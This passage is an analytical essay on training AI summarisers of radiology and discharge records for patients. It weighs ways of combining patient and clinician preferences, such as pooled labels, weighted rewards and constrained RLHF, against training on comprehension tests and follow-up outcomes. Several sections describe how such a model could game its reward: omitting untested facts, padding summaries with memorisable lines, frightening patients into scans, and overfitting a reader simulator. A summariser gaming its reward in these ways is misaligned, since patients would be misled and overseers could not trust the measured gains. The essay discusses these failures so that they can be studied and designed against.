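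Culture can affect who should hear the news and when. One patient may want to read a result alone, while another may want a son or daughter to hear it first. But people from the same background differ, so a model that guessed a patient's wishes from her name or language would often be wrong. A stranger rating two texts can't ask her what she wants, but a clinician who knows her can, and so can a hospital when she signs up for its portal.

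### Choosing not to know

Even if most patients "prefer to put themselves unreservedly in the hands of their doctors", as one appeal judge thought in *Sidaway*, that does not show what a particular patient wants. The UK Supreme Court dealt with this in *Montgomery* by leaving the choice to the individual. A doctor need not discuss the risks of treatment with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not. Deciding whether she has made this clear may take judgement, but not medical expertise. In *McCulloch*, the court likewise said that a patient can ask for more or less information about alternative treatments than the doctor would otherwise have to give.

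The argument from autonomy supports a patient's choice not to be told, since a person who controls her own information can also refuse it. But lay raters' preferences are not evidence that a patient has made this choice. A rater who picks R over S has already read about the nodule in S and is choosing for somebody else. A patient who receives only R can't have chosen not to be told, because she doesn't know there is anything to refuse.

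Clinicians' ratings can penalise a summary for respecting a patient's wishes. A clinician who compares a summary with the record would count a missing nodule as an omission, even if the patient had asked not to read about such findings. To judge the summary fairly, the clinician would also need to see the patient's request.

Suppose that before her scan the woman asked the hospital to put nothing in her summary except the cause of her pain, and to leave everything else to her GP. An honest summary could then read:

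> Your pain comes from a small kidney stone, which should pass by itself. You asked us not to include anything else here. Your GP will read the full report and contact you if you need more tests.

The last two sentences wouldn't reveal whether the scan had found anything if everyone who made this request received them. Unlike R, this summary doesn't suggest that the stone was the only finding. It is safe only if the GP reads the report and arranges the chest scan, and someone will eventually have to tell the patient why she needs one. *Montgomery* allows patients to decline to hear about the risks of treatment, but it doesn't settle how far a doctor may comply with a patient's wish not to hear about a possible cancer.

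## Ways to combine the two groups' preferences

A developer who wants both patients and clinicians to influence a summariser has to decide what happens when the two groups disagree. The simplest approach is to train on everyone's labels pooled together. For the woman with the kidney stone, this can produce summary R or summary K, even though both groups could accept summary S. Most alternatives give the two groups different roles.

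### Pooling the labels

Suppose all patients rank the summaries R, S, K from best to worst, because R is calm and K is unreadable. Suppose all clinicians rank them K, S, R, because they value completeness most. (Many real clinicians would put S first, a case considered below.) Raters compare all three pairs equally often, and patients provide a share $p$ of the labels.

| Summary | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average win rate |
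|---|---|---|---|
| R | $p$ (against S) | $p$ (against K) | $p$ |
| S | $1-p$ (against R) | $p$ (against K) | 0.5 |
| K | $1-p$ (against R) | $1-p$ (against S) | $1-p$ |

R has the highest win rate when patients supply more than half the labels, and K does when they supply less than half. S never wins outright, but nobody ranks it last.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to a mixed group's labels with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks texts by their average win rate. This amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited labels and pairs drawn evenly from all the texts.

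Training then magnifies a small majority. If patients supply 60% of the labels, the best-fitting rewards put R about 0.27 points above S, and S about 0.27 points above K. With $\beta = 0.1$, a summariser that initially wrote all three equally often would end up writing R about 93% of the time. If patients supplied 40% of the labels, it would end up writing K about 93% of the time. Whether patients are told about their nodules could therefore depend on the budget for hiring each group.

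The result is better if clinicians rank the summaries S, K, R. The average win rate of S is then $1 - p/2$, so S wins unless patients supply more than two-thirds of the labels. But this depends on K being among the drafts. At $p = 0.6$, most labels favour R over S, and S wins overall only because everyone prefers it to K. If the developer dropped K from the comparisons as obviously unsuitable, R would win.

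Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may also have a reason to misstate their preferences. Clinicians who honestly rank K first would get R at $p = 0.6$. If they pretended to prefer S to K, they would get S, which they like better than R. Paid raters probably wouldn't bother, but a professional body or a patients' group might organise its members to do so.

### What the labels leave out

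A label records which text a rater preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A few users badly need to know about them. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to leave the grants out, because a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

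Comparisons record which summary someone prefers but not how strongly, so one patient's mild liking for a shorter summary cancels out one clinician's fear that the reader will miss a cancer. There is a proof that no method can always work out from such comparisons which text does the most good on average, even with unlimited labels.

Developers can at least avoid treating disagreement as error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of paired answers from general chatbots, with each pair rated by several people. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Over 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Standard reward models still tended to score one answer clearly higher, much as they did when raters agreed.

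One way to combine the preferences is to train the reward model to favour a text strongly only when raters nearly all agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, added a term to the training loss to do this. On questions with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. However, they estimated how much people would disagree from ten language-model judgements of each pair of texts. Those judgements may not reflect what patients and clinicians disagree about. The number of people who object also doesn't measure how serious the objection is.

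Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more cautious method that estimates a range of possible scores for each text and ranks texts by the bottom of that range. This would probably favour S, since one group strongly dislikes R and the other strongly dislikes K. The researchers tested the method on chatbot labels that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was almost as accurate at predicting which answers people found helpful, at 66% compared with 68% for the standard model.

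The cautious method can account only for disagreement recorded in the labels. If few raters have seen the record, hardly anyone will object to R, and its range of scores will look safe.

### Separate scores with weights

A developer can also keep the labels apart and train one reward model on patients' choices and another on clinicians'. The summariser then learns from a weighted average:

$$r = w\,r_P + (1-w)\,r_C$$

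The combined reward is $w r_P + (1-w) r_C$, where $r_P$ is the patients' reward, $r_C$ is the clinicians' reward, and $w$ is the weight on patients. Suppose 62% of patients choose R over S, and 82% choose S over K. Their reward model might then give R 2 points, S 1.5 and K 0. If clinicians have the reverse preferences in the same proportions, their model gives K 2 points, S 1.5 and R 0. The combined reward is then $2w$ for R, $2(1-w)$ for K and always 1.5 for S, so S scores highest for any weight between 0.25 and 0.75.

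Pooling equal numbers of these labels would also make S the winner. The main advantage of separate models is that the developer must choose the weight openly and can change it without collecting new labels.

The two groups' reward scales are not really comparable. Rewards reflect how consistently a group's members agree, so a group that is often divided has less influence than its weight suggests. If clinicians are split on whether to include a fever warning, the warning earns a small reward even if it could save a life. A weighted average also lets a large enough gain in the patients' reward outweigh any objection from clinicians, including that the summary omits a nodule.

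How much weight each group's preferences should get may depend on which errors matter most. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, the judge's preference between Llama 3.3, a general model, and Med42, a medical one, often reversed when the question changed from omissions to additions. An omission was a fact in both the notes and the physician's summary that the model left out. An addition was a fact from the notes that the model included but the physician left out, as a clinician might with the kidney cyst.

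| Question to the judge | Preferred Llama 3.3 | Preferred Med42 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which has fewer omissions? | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Which has fewer additions? | 159 | 21 | 20 |
| Which is better overall? | 77 | 86 | 37 |

The reversals may be partly due to Med42 including more facts, which makes omissions rarer and additions more common. A developer would choose Med42 if mainly worried about omissions, or Llama if mainly worried about clutter. The two models nearly tie on the overall question, which hides that choice. The analysis was exploratory and involved no patients, and clinicians did not make the comparisons, so it can't show how either group would want omissions weighed against clutter.

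### A limit on harm

Instead of trading patients' preferences against clinicians' concerns at a fixed rate, a developer can give patients what they like best within a limit that clinicians set:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[r_P(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_C(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $c_C$ is a cost model, trained on clinicians' judgements of how harmful each summary $y$ of record $x$ is, and $d$ is the highest average harm they will accept. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also applies. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach for chatbots. They turned the limit into a price, using a standard technique called the Lagrangian method:

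$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[r_P(x,y)] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[c_C(x,y)] - d\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much reward a summary loses for harm. Training alternates between improving the summariser with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$. When average harm is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful summaries lose more reward, and when it is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and patients' preferences count for more.

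Dai and colleagues asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately. Pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a small chatbot fell from 53% to 2.5% on a test set that included many provocative prompts, and people also found the answers more helpful. The method adjusted the weight on harm during training, and none of the seven fixed weights the team tried balanced the two aims as well. The raters were crowdworkers checking for general kinds of harm, so the results don't show how well clinicians' judgements of omissions would work.

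A weakness of the method is that it limits only average harm. Suppose a summary has a harm score of 1 if it omits something the patient must act on and 0 otherwise, and clinicians limit the average score to 5%. Patients give R half a point more than S. Ignoring the penalty for drift, the summariser would best satisfy patients within this limit by writing R 5% of the time and S otherwise, so one woman in twenty would still not hear about her nodule. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds of R and S, the weight on harm would settle at about 0.79, just high enough to hold R at 5%.

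The average also covers different patients. If only 4% of records contained a finding that needed follow-up, a summariser could omit every such finding and stay within the limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem, which they call "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their cost model, zero is the boundary of safety and very safe answers have negative costs, so an answer with a cost of −10 can make up for a dangerous one with a cost of 5. To prevent this, they replace each negative cost with zero. They tried this on a chatbot whose average cost was already acceptable although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Ordinary constrained training brought little further improvement, while their method reduced the number of unsafe answers.

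For the nodule, the obvious solution is a limit of zero, but this would cover only the harm that the cost model detects. In the later rounds of Dai and colleagues' training, the cost models correctly classified only about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints (2025)* points out that the trained model is not guaranteed to meet even the average limit, and adds a statistical test meant to ensure that it probably does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (2026)* leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. This might let a hospital tighten the limit without retraining, but it would still need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous omission.

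### A safety check before patients choose

A stricter method rejects unsafe drafts before patients choose. Someone with the record, or a program that can search it, removes every draft that omits a fact the patient must act on. Patients, or a reward model trained on their choices, then pick from the rest. In the example, the check removes R. All the patients prefer S to K, so S wins regardless of how many patients and clinicians there are.

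The check has to be very accurate, because patients' preferences can favour the errors it misses. Suppose 10% of drafts omit the nodule and the check catches 90% of those, so 1% of all drafts omit the nodule and pass. If the summariser sent a random draft from those that passed, about 1.1% of patients would receive a summary without the nodule. But suppose it writes eight drafts and a reward model picks the one patients would like best, which is always one without the nodule if any has passed. The share of patients affected is then $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%, and it rises with the number of drafts. A second, independent check of the chosen summary would help, but running the same check again might repeat the mistake.

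If the developer removes the rejected drafts from the training data, the summariser trains only on pairs such as S and K, in which patients reward plain language and a calm tone. Those pairs don't teach it that omitting the nodule is a bad way to sound calm. The developer should therefore keep R in the data as the losing text in a pair with S, labelled by the check rather than by patients.

Clinicians could misuse the check by making it too strict. If they rejected any draft that left out the cyst, S would fail, leaving only K. The rule needs to list the essential facts, and clinicians should have to justify additions to that list.

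### A model for each audience

A developer could train one model on clinicians' preferences to write summaries for clinicians, and another on patients' preferences to write summaries for patients. The GP would get K, which is a good summary for a GP, and neither group would need to compromise on length or vocabulary.

But a second model trained only on patients' labels would write R. Separate models resolve the disagreement about style but leave the patient without the clinicians' safety judgement. They could also make mistakes harder to notice. A GP who reads about the nodule in K might assume that the woman has read about it too, and wait for her to book the scan. Each patient-facing summary therefore needs to contain the essential facts from the clinician's version.

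### Clinicians choose the facts and patients choose the wording

The two groups can also divide the work by what each can judge. Clinicians list the facts a summary must contain, such as the stone, the nodule and the chest scan in six months. Patients then compare summaries that contain all of them and choose the one they find clearest and kindest. Patients would have less say than they do under British consent law, where their perspective determines which risks are material.

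The list of facts a summary must include should come from the patient's record, not from clinicians' past summaries. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' discharge summaries had support in the notes the models received. A model that had to include the rest might invent facts, which is also a risk when training on clinicians' edits.

Changing the wording without changing the facts is harder than it sounds. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) had language models add empathy to 163 replies that physicians had sent to prostate cancer patients through a hospital portal. These were replies to messages, not summaries. An automatic check found that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92% of the original medical facts, and that about 9% of the facts in its versions had no support in the physician's reply. Three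 smaller models kept only 78% to 80%, and 21% to 25% of their facts were unsupported. The true figures are probably somewhat better, since human reviewers of one model's edits judged about a quarter of the flagged losses and a sixth of the flagged additions to be false alarms.

Some of the changes mattered clinically. Two urologists flagged 32 of the 163 edits by a small Llama model as potentially invented or inaccurate. In 13 of these, the model recommended follow-up that the physician hadn't mentioned. Another 11 contained assumptions or factual errors, and a few contained false reassurance, needlessly alarming statements or irrelevant advice.

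When Luo and colleagues told Gemini to be more empathetic, it kept about as many of the physician's facts as before but invented more of its own. The share of its facts that were supported fell from 0.91 to 0.80 when it was told to be highly empathetic, and to 0.78 when told to be extremely empathetic. If patients' preferences rewarded warmth, they could similarly push a summariser to add content even when clinicians had fixed the list. Stricter instructions raised the supported share from 0.89 to 0.93 on general medical questions, but there were only 14 of these.

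Patients seem to like rewritten answers. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), language models reworded experts' answers to medical questions under instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing. The benefit depended on how readable the original answers were.

| Source of the answers | Patients' comprehensibility rating, original | Patients' comprehensibility rating, rewritten | Experts' accuracy rating, original | Experts' accuracy rating, rewritten |
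|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official health websites | 2.10 | 4.40 to 4.60 | 5.00 | 4.00 to 5.00 |
| Online consultations | 4.70 | 4.85 to 4.98 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

Barone and colleagues conclude that no model surpassed physicians on accuracy, style or precision. But experts gave the original answers 5 out of 5 on all three, so no rewrite could have scored higher. The low accuracy ratings for rewritten consultations are also weak evidence that rewriting makes answers less accurate. They have a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what two ratings of 1 and 5 would produce, so each average may come from two experts who completely disagreed. The study gives better evidence that patients welcome rewriting.

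A list of required facts can also miss changes in emphasis. Suppose a friendlier version of S described the woman's nodule as "harmless" and the chest scan as something she "might like" to have. The stone, the nodule and the scan would all still appear, but she would have less reason to get scanned. So the list has to record how certain each finding is and how firmly the doctor recommends each action, and someone has to check the final wording against it.

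Patients could also add topics to the list, such as whether it is safe to fly with a kidney stone, and a clinician could supply the answers. Adding a topic for everyone carries little risk beyond making summaries longer. But each patient should decide whether to leave out an essential fact, so a panel's votes shouldn't be enough to take the nodule off the list.

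## Training on understanding and outcomes instead of preferences

A summariser trained on both patients' and clinicians' preferences still learns mainly from what people like. A developer could instead reward it when readers understand a summary or act on it correctly. The training methods would hardly change. For example, the developer would build a preference pair by labelling the summary that readers understood better as preferred, whether or not they liked it.

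The possible signals differ mostly in speed. A comprehension test takes minutes, a follow-up scan takes months, and a death from cancer may take years. The slower signals are closer to what patients care about but harder to trace back to a few sentences in a summary.

### Comprehension tests

A short test for the woman with the kidney stone might ask:

1. What is causing your pain? (A kidney stone.)
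2. Did the scan show anything else that needs checking? (Yes, a spot in the right lung.)
3. Which test do you need next, and when? (A CT scan of the chest in six months.)

Suppose 100 lay readers see each summary and answer in their own words. The results below are invented to show how the scores might look.

| Correct answers | R | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Question 2 | 0% | 35% | 85% |
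| Question 3 | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Average | 32% | 42% | 88% |

R loses points for the missing nodule even though none of its readers could have noticed the omission. This works only if the questions are written from the record. Questions written from R would all be about the stone, and R would score close to 100%.

The test also penalises K for its vocabulary. It would miss an unsupported statement unless one of the questions covered it, because people can understand a false sentence. The developer would still need to check each summary against the record, as in the DPO experiments that used record-checked claims.

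A summariser could raise its score on the test by learning which facts the questions usually cover and leaving out the rest. Changing the questions often would make this harder. Readers who can still see the text can also copy "CT chest" into an answer without knowing what it means.

The main expense is recruiting enough readers to test thousands of drafts. Language models are much cheaper, but they can already interpret the term "calculus", so K might score as well as S.

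Trials suggest that plain-language versions improve test scores. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes an experiment in which each participant read two original discharge notes and two that GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. For all four diagnoses, participants answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the plain versions.

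Such tests are rare in radiology. Among the 49 studies in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, only one randomised trial, by Berigan and colleagues, tested comprehension directly. Patients who received AI summaries understood more, but the summaries reached them after a median delay of about three to four days, and 80% needed substantial editing, mostly to remove speculation or overconfident statements. The trial therefore measured the benefit of edited summaries, and a model rewarded for the patients' scores would get credit for the editors' work.

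In a trial of simplified CT reports, people with cancer found them less burdensome to read than the originals, but The ASCO Post reports that the AI had introduced clinically relevant errors. The patients knew which version they had and were assigned to it only partly at random. Hellmich (2025) adds that researchers have not yet studied whether such reports improve patients' health.

A patient's confidence about the next step is weaker evidence of understanding than their ability to name it. According to *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, online volunteers who read AI summaries of lung-screening scans reported better understanding and more confidence about what to do next, but urgency, next steps and risk were among the main communication needs that remained unresolved. Questions 2 and 3 test two of these directly.

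### Personalised summaries

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on ratings and comprehension, though it studied summaries of medical research reviews, not patients' records. Fifty lay people each read three summaries written by experts. For three other reviews, they put at least three questions to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote each of them a personal summary. The average comprehension score was 9.03 for the experts' summaries and 9.83 for the personal ones (a difference of 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personal summaries and 13 scored lower.

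People also rated the personal summaries higher on all nine qualities the researchers asked about. But the ratings were unrelated to the test scores, with correlations no larger than 0.08. Guo and colleagues had found only a weak link in a larger group.

Personalisation may not have caused the higher scores. Asking questions about a review is a way of studying it, and practice may also have helped, because everyone read the experts' summaries first. Only 50 of the 128 people eligible to start the study finished it.

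The reduction in safety appeared in a separate experiment, in which five models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. When GPT-5.2 received a structured profile of the reader, its summaries covered 56% of the reader's questions, up from 43%. The share of simplified claims that the source supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2%. The share of added explanations that an automatic check could confirm from five extracts of medical literature fell from 64% to 51%.

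Many of the unconfirmed explanations may be true, since five extracts can't cover everything. Chan and colleagues also didn't run these checks on the summaries people read, so the gain in understanding and the loss of accuracy were measured on different texts. Still, a developer who rewarded comprehension alone would have little protection against such errors.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, a clinician asks patients to explain the plan in their own words, then goes over anything they have misunderstood. To use this for training, a developer would have patients read a summary and restate the plan, then have someone mark their answers against the medical record.

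Teach-back can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about. After reading S, the woman might say that the stone has spread to her lung, or that she should wait six months for it to pass. Teach-back also gives fewer hints than a comprehension test. A reader of R could learn from Question 3 that she needs another test, but she couldn't learn that from being asked "What will you do now?"

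A clinician needs several minutes to listen to each answer and mark it. Some clinicians already use teach-back, and a hospital could record those conversations with patients' consent. The developer should use only the patient's first attempt, because later attempts also reflect the clinician's explanation.

A summariser could game teach-back by ending every summary with a sentence to memorise, such as "I need a chest CT in six months." Memorising it might help the woman keep her appointment, but she could repeat it without knowing why she needs the scan. Asking her why would expose this. Markers may also give fluent speakers too much credit, which would push the model towards summaries that suit educated readers.

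### Good models and bad decisions

Even an accurate model may not help people decide well. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

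All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the details they need. The participants also had to type messages to the model, which readers of a summary don't do. But the gap shows why a developer can't infer the quality of readers' decisions from the quality of the model's answers.

Asking people what they intend to do is an easy substitute for observing their decisions. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) describes a trial in Croatia in which 133 people with breast cancer read summaries about exercise and psychological support. Half read versions by ChatGPT and half read the originals from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Overall, the two groups understood the summaries about equally well and were about equally likely to say they would follow the advice. Those who read ChatGPT's summary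 on psychological support were more confident in their decisions. Rewarding confidence would have favoured that summary, with no evidence that it led to better choices.

### Reinforcement learning on readers' decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo et al., October 2026) showed that a developer can train a model on the decisions people make. The researchers tested the method outside medicine. Volunteers read short posts and judged whether a person or AI had written each one. Half were real Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and half were rewrites by GPT-5.4. Each post came with an explanation that gave a few hints, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict.

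The method, called HD-RL, has three stages. First, the team collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, using explanations by leading commercial models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Next, the team trained a simulator to predict how readers would answer, given a post and an explanation. The simulator then took the place of the reward model while Qwen 3.6, an open model, learned to write explanations. The reward was

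$$r(x,e,y) = \log S(a=y \mid x,e)$$

where $x$ is the post, $e$ the explanation, $y$ the correct answer and $a$ the reader's answer. $S$ is the simulator's estimate of the probability that the reader answers correctly. Because of the logarithm, raising that probability from 10% to 20% earns as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so small improvements count for most where nearly everyone is wrong. The training objective also included small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model.

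For comparison, the team trained three other copies of Qwen. One was trained on 18,891 choices people had made between explanations, as in ordinary RLHF. Another was rewarded for classifying posts correctly itself. The third was trained with HD-RL, but a language model made the decisions instead of people. New volunteers then judged new posts with help from one of the models, assigned at random.

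| Training signal | Readers' accuracy | Readers' accuracy on AI-written posts | Accuracy predicted by the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| A language model's decisions | 55.1% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| The model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 48.1% | 48.4% |
| People's preferences (RLHF) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 51.4% |

After adjustment for differences among readers and among posts, accuracy was 63.8% with HD-RL, 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model and 50.2% with no explanation. HD-RL had a similar advantage when volunteers guessed the party of American politicians from their speeches, with accuracy of 61.7% against 51.2% with explanations from a prompted model.

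The RLHF result is the most relevant to medical summaries. People preferred the RLHF model's explanations to the commercial models' 62.2% of the time, as the training intended, but the explanations gave readers little help. This may be because people couldn't tell which explanations were misleading, much as lay raters can't tell that summary R omits a nodule. When one explanation of an AI-written post pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author, people chose the first only 50.8% of the time.

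The model trained on its own accuracy classified 85.6% of posts correctly, but people who read its explanations got only 54.7% right, a gap like the one Bean and colleagues found. Language models were also poor stand-ins for readers. A language model given the original explanations was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers, probably because it could recognise AI text without help.

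The last column of the table shows a form of gaming. The simulator overestimated readers' accuracy only for HD-RL, the one model trained to score well on it. Its prediction was about 7 points higher than the accuracy real readers achieved. The remaining improvement was real, but measuring it required new decisions by people. A developer who kept training against the same simulator could see the reward rise while readers stopped improving.

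HD-RL also rewards a correct answer regardless of how the reader reached it. 81.4% of its explanations of AI-written posts were automatically classified as pointing towards AI, compared with under 40% for each of the other methods. Some readers may simply have followed the hints. A medical summariser trained this way could pressure women into booking chest scans without helping them understand why.

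Two other differences matter for medicine. Shu and colleagues' readers could compare the explanation with the post, but a patient usually can't compare her summary with the record. The posts were also split evenly between the two answers. If every patient in the training data needed a scan, the model could score perfectly by telling everyone to have one, so the data would need to include many patients who should do nothing.

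### Completed follow-up

A hospital can check whether the woman had her chest CT within, say, eight months. This signal can reveal problems that no test of the text would, such as a summary she never opened. However, her attendance also depends on whether her GP orders the scan, what it costs and how far she has to travel.

Because so many other things influence attendance, a developer would need large groups to see the effect of the wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attendance from 80% to 85%, a trial would need about 900 women per group. That is feasible for comparing two finished models, but not for scoring every draft during training. The trial could also show whether a quick test predicts attendance. If women who answered question 3 correctly were much more likely to have the scan, developers could train on that question with more confidence.

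The easiest way to game this signal is to frighten people. A summary that said "This could be lung cancer" would be true, and might bring more women back than S does. It would also cause more distress, which attendance figures don't measure, so the hospital would have to track worry and unnecessary tests as well.

### Health events

Follow-up is meant to prevent late diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths, but these are too rare and slow to guide most training. On the earlier assumptions, within five years lung cancer would kill about 12 or 13 of every 1,000 women who received R, and 7 of every 1,000 who received S if they all had their scans. A trial would need about 5,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no ethics committee should allow anyone to send women R. The difference in deaths between two acceptable summaries would be much smaller, so a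 trial comparing them would need far more women.

A model could also improve these figures while harming patients. Sending everyone for more scans might prevent a few deaths but cause thousands of false alarms. Hospital data can also mislead, because a patient who becomes ill and goes to another hospital may appear to have stayed well.

Trials of AI summaries in 2026 measured how consultations went, not health events. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received plain-language summaries beforehand described better interactions with their doctors. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) covers what appears to be the same trial, in Germany. Satisfaction rose modestly and consultations were shorter, but the researchers did not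 analyse effects on health. Shorter consultations are welcome if patients arrive better informed, but they would be a bad reward for training a model, because a patient who doesn't know about her nodule also has less to discuss.

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two trials of this kind in Dresden. Under the protocol, medical staff validate the AI's text before patients see it, so these trials, too, would test the model and the staff's checks together.

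A London trial used clinicians' forecasts of harm instead. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that clinicians checked 645 discharge summaries by GPT-4o mini and 649 by doctors against the full records. They were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's summaries than the doctors' with few or no edits. For errors in requested actions and plans after discharge, they gave a potential harm score of 3 or more to 26.8% of the AI's summaries and 51.5% of the doctors'.

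These forecasts are more informative than a general preference because the clinicians were predicting consequences and had the records. They are also available immediately. But the clinicians reviewed old cases, so the AI's summaries didn't help or harm anyone, and any error they missed counted as harmless.

### Who writes the questions

Training a model on patients' understanding still requires someone to decide what patients should understand. In Chan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o proposed ten questions about each research review, and three medical annotators chose four of them. When the annotators worked on the same ten reviews, their selections overlapped by only 41%, roughly equivalent to two people agreeing on two or three of their four questions. They settled their differences by discussion. Several sets of questions may have been reasonable, but a model trained on one set would learn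 to emphasise different facts from a model trained on another.

The choice of questions can change which summary scores highest. Suppose the developer replaced question 3 with "Will the stone pass by itself?", and that 95% of R's readers, 60% of K's and 95% of S's answered correctly. R's average would rise from 32% to 63% and K's from 42% to 45%, so R would score higher than K even though it omits the nodule. Clinicians would probably object to this change. Patients might want a different question, such as whether it is safe to fly next week, which none of the three summaries answers.

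Training on outcomes involves the same kind of choice. Suppose another woman with the same nodule also has severe heart failure. She reads S, understands that the nodule could be an early cancer, and declines the scan because she wouldn't want treatment whatever it showed. She would get full marks on the comprehension test, and a doctor who knew her might think she had decided well. But if the model were rewarded for completed scans, her summary would count as a failure, and training would make the model more likely to pressure similar patients.
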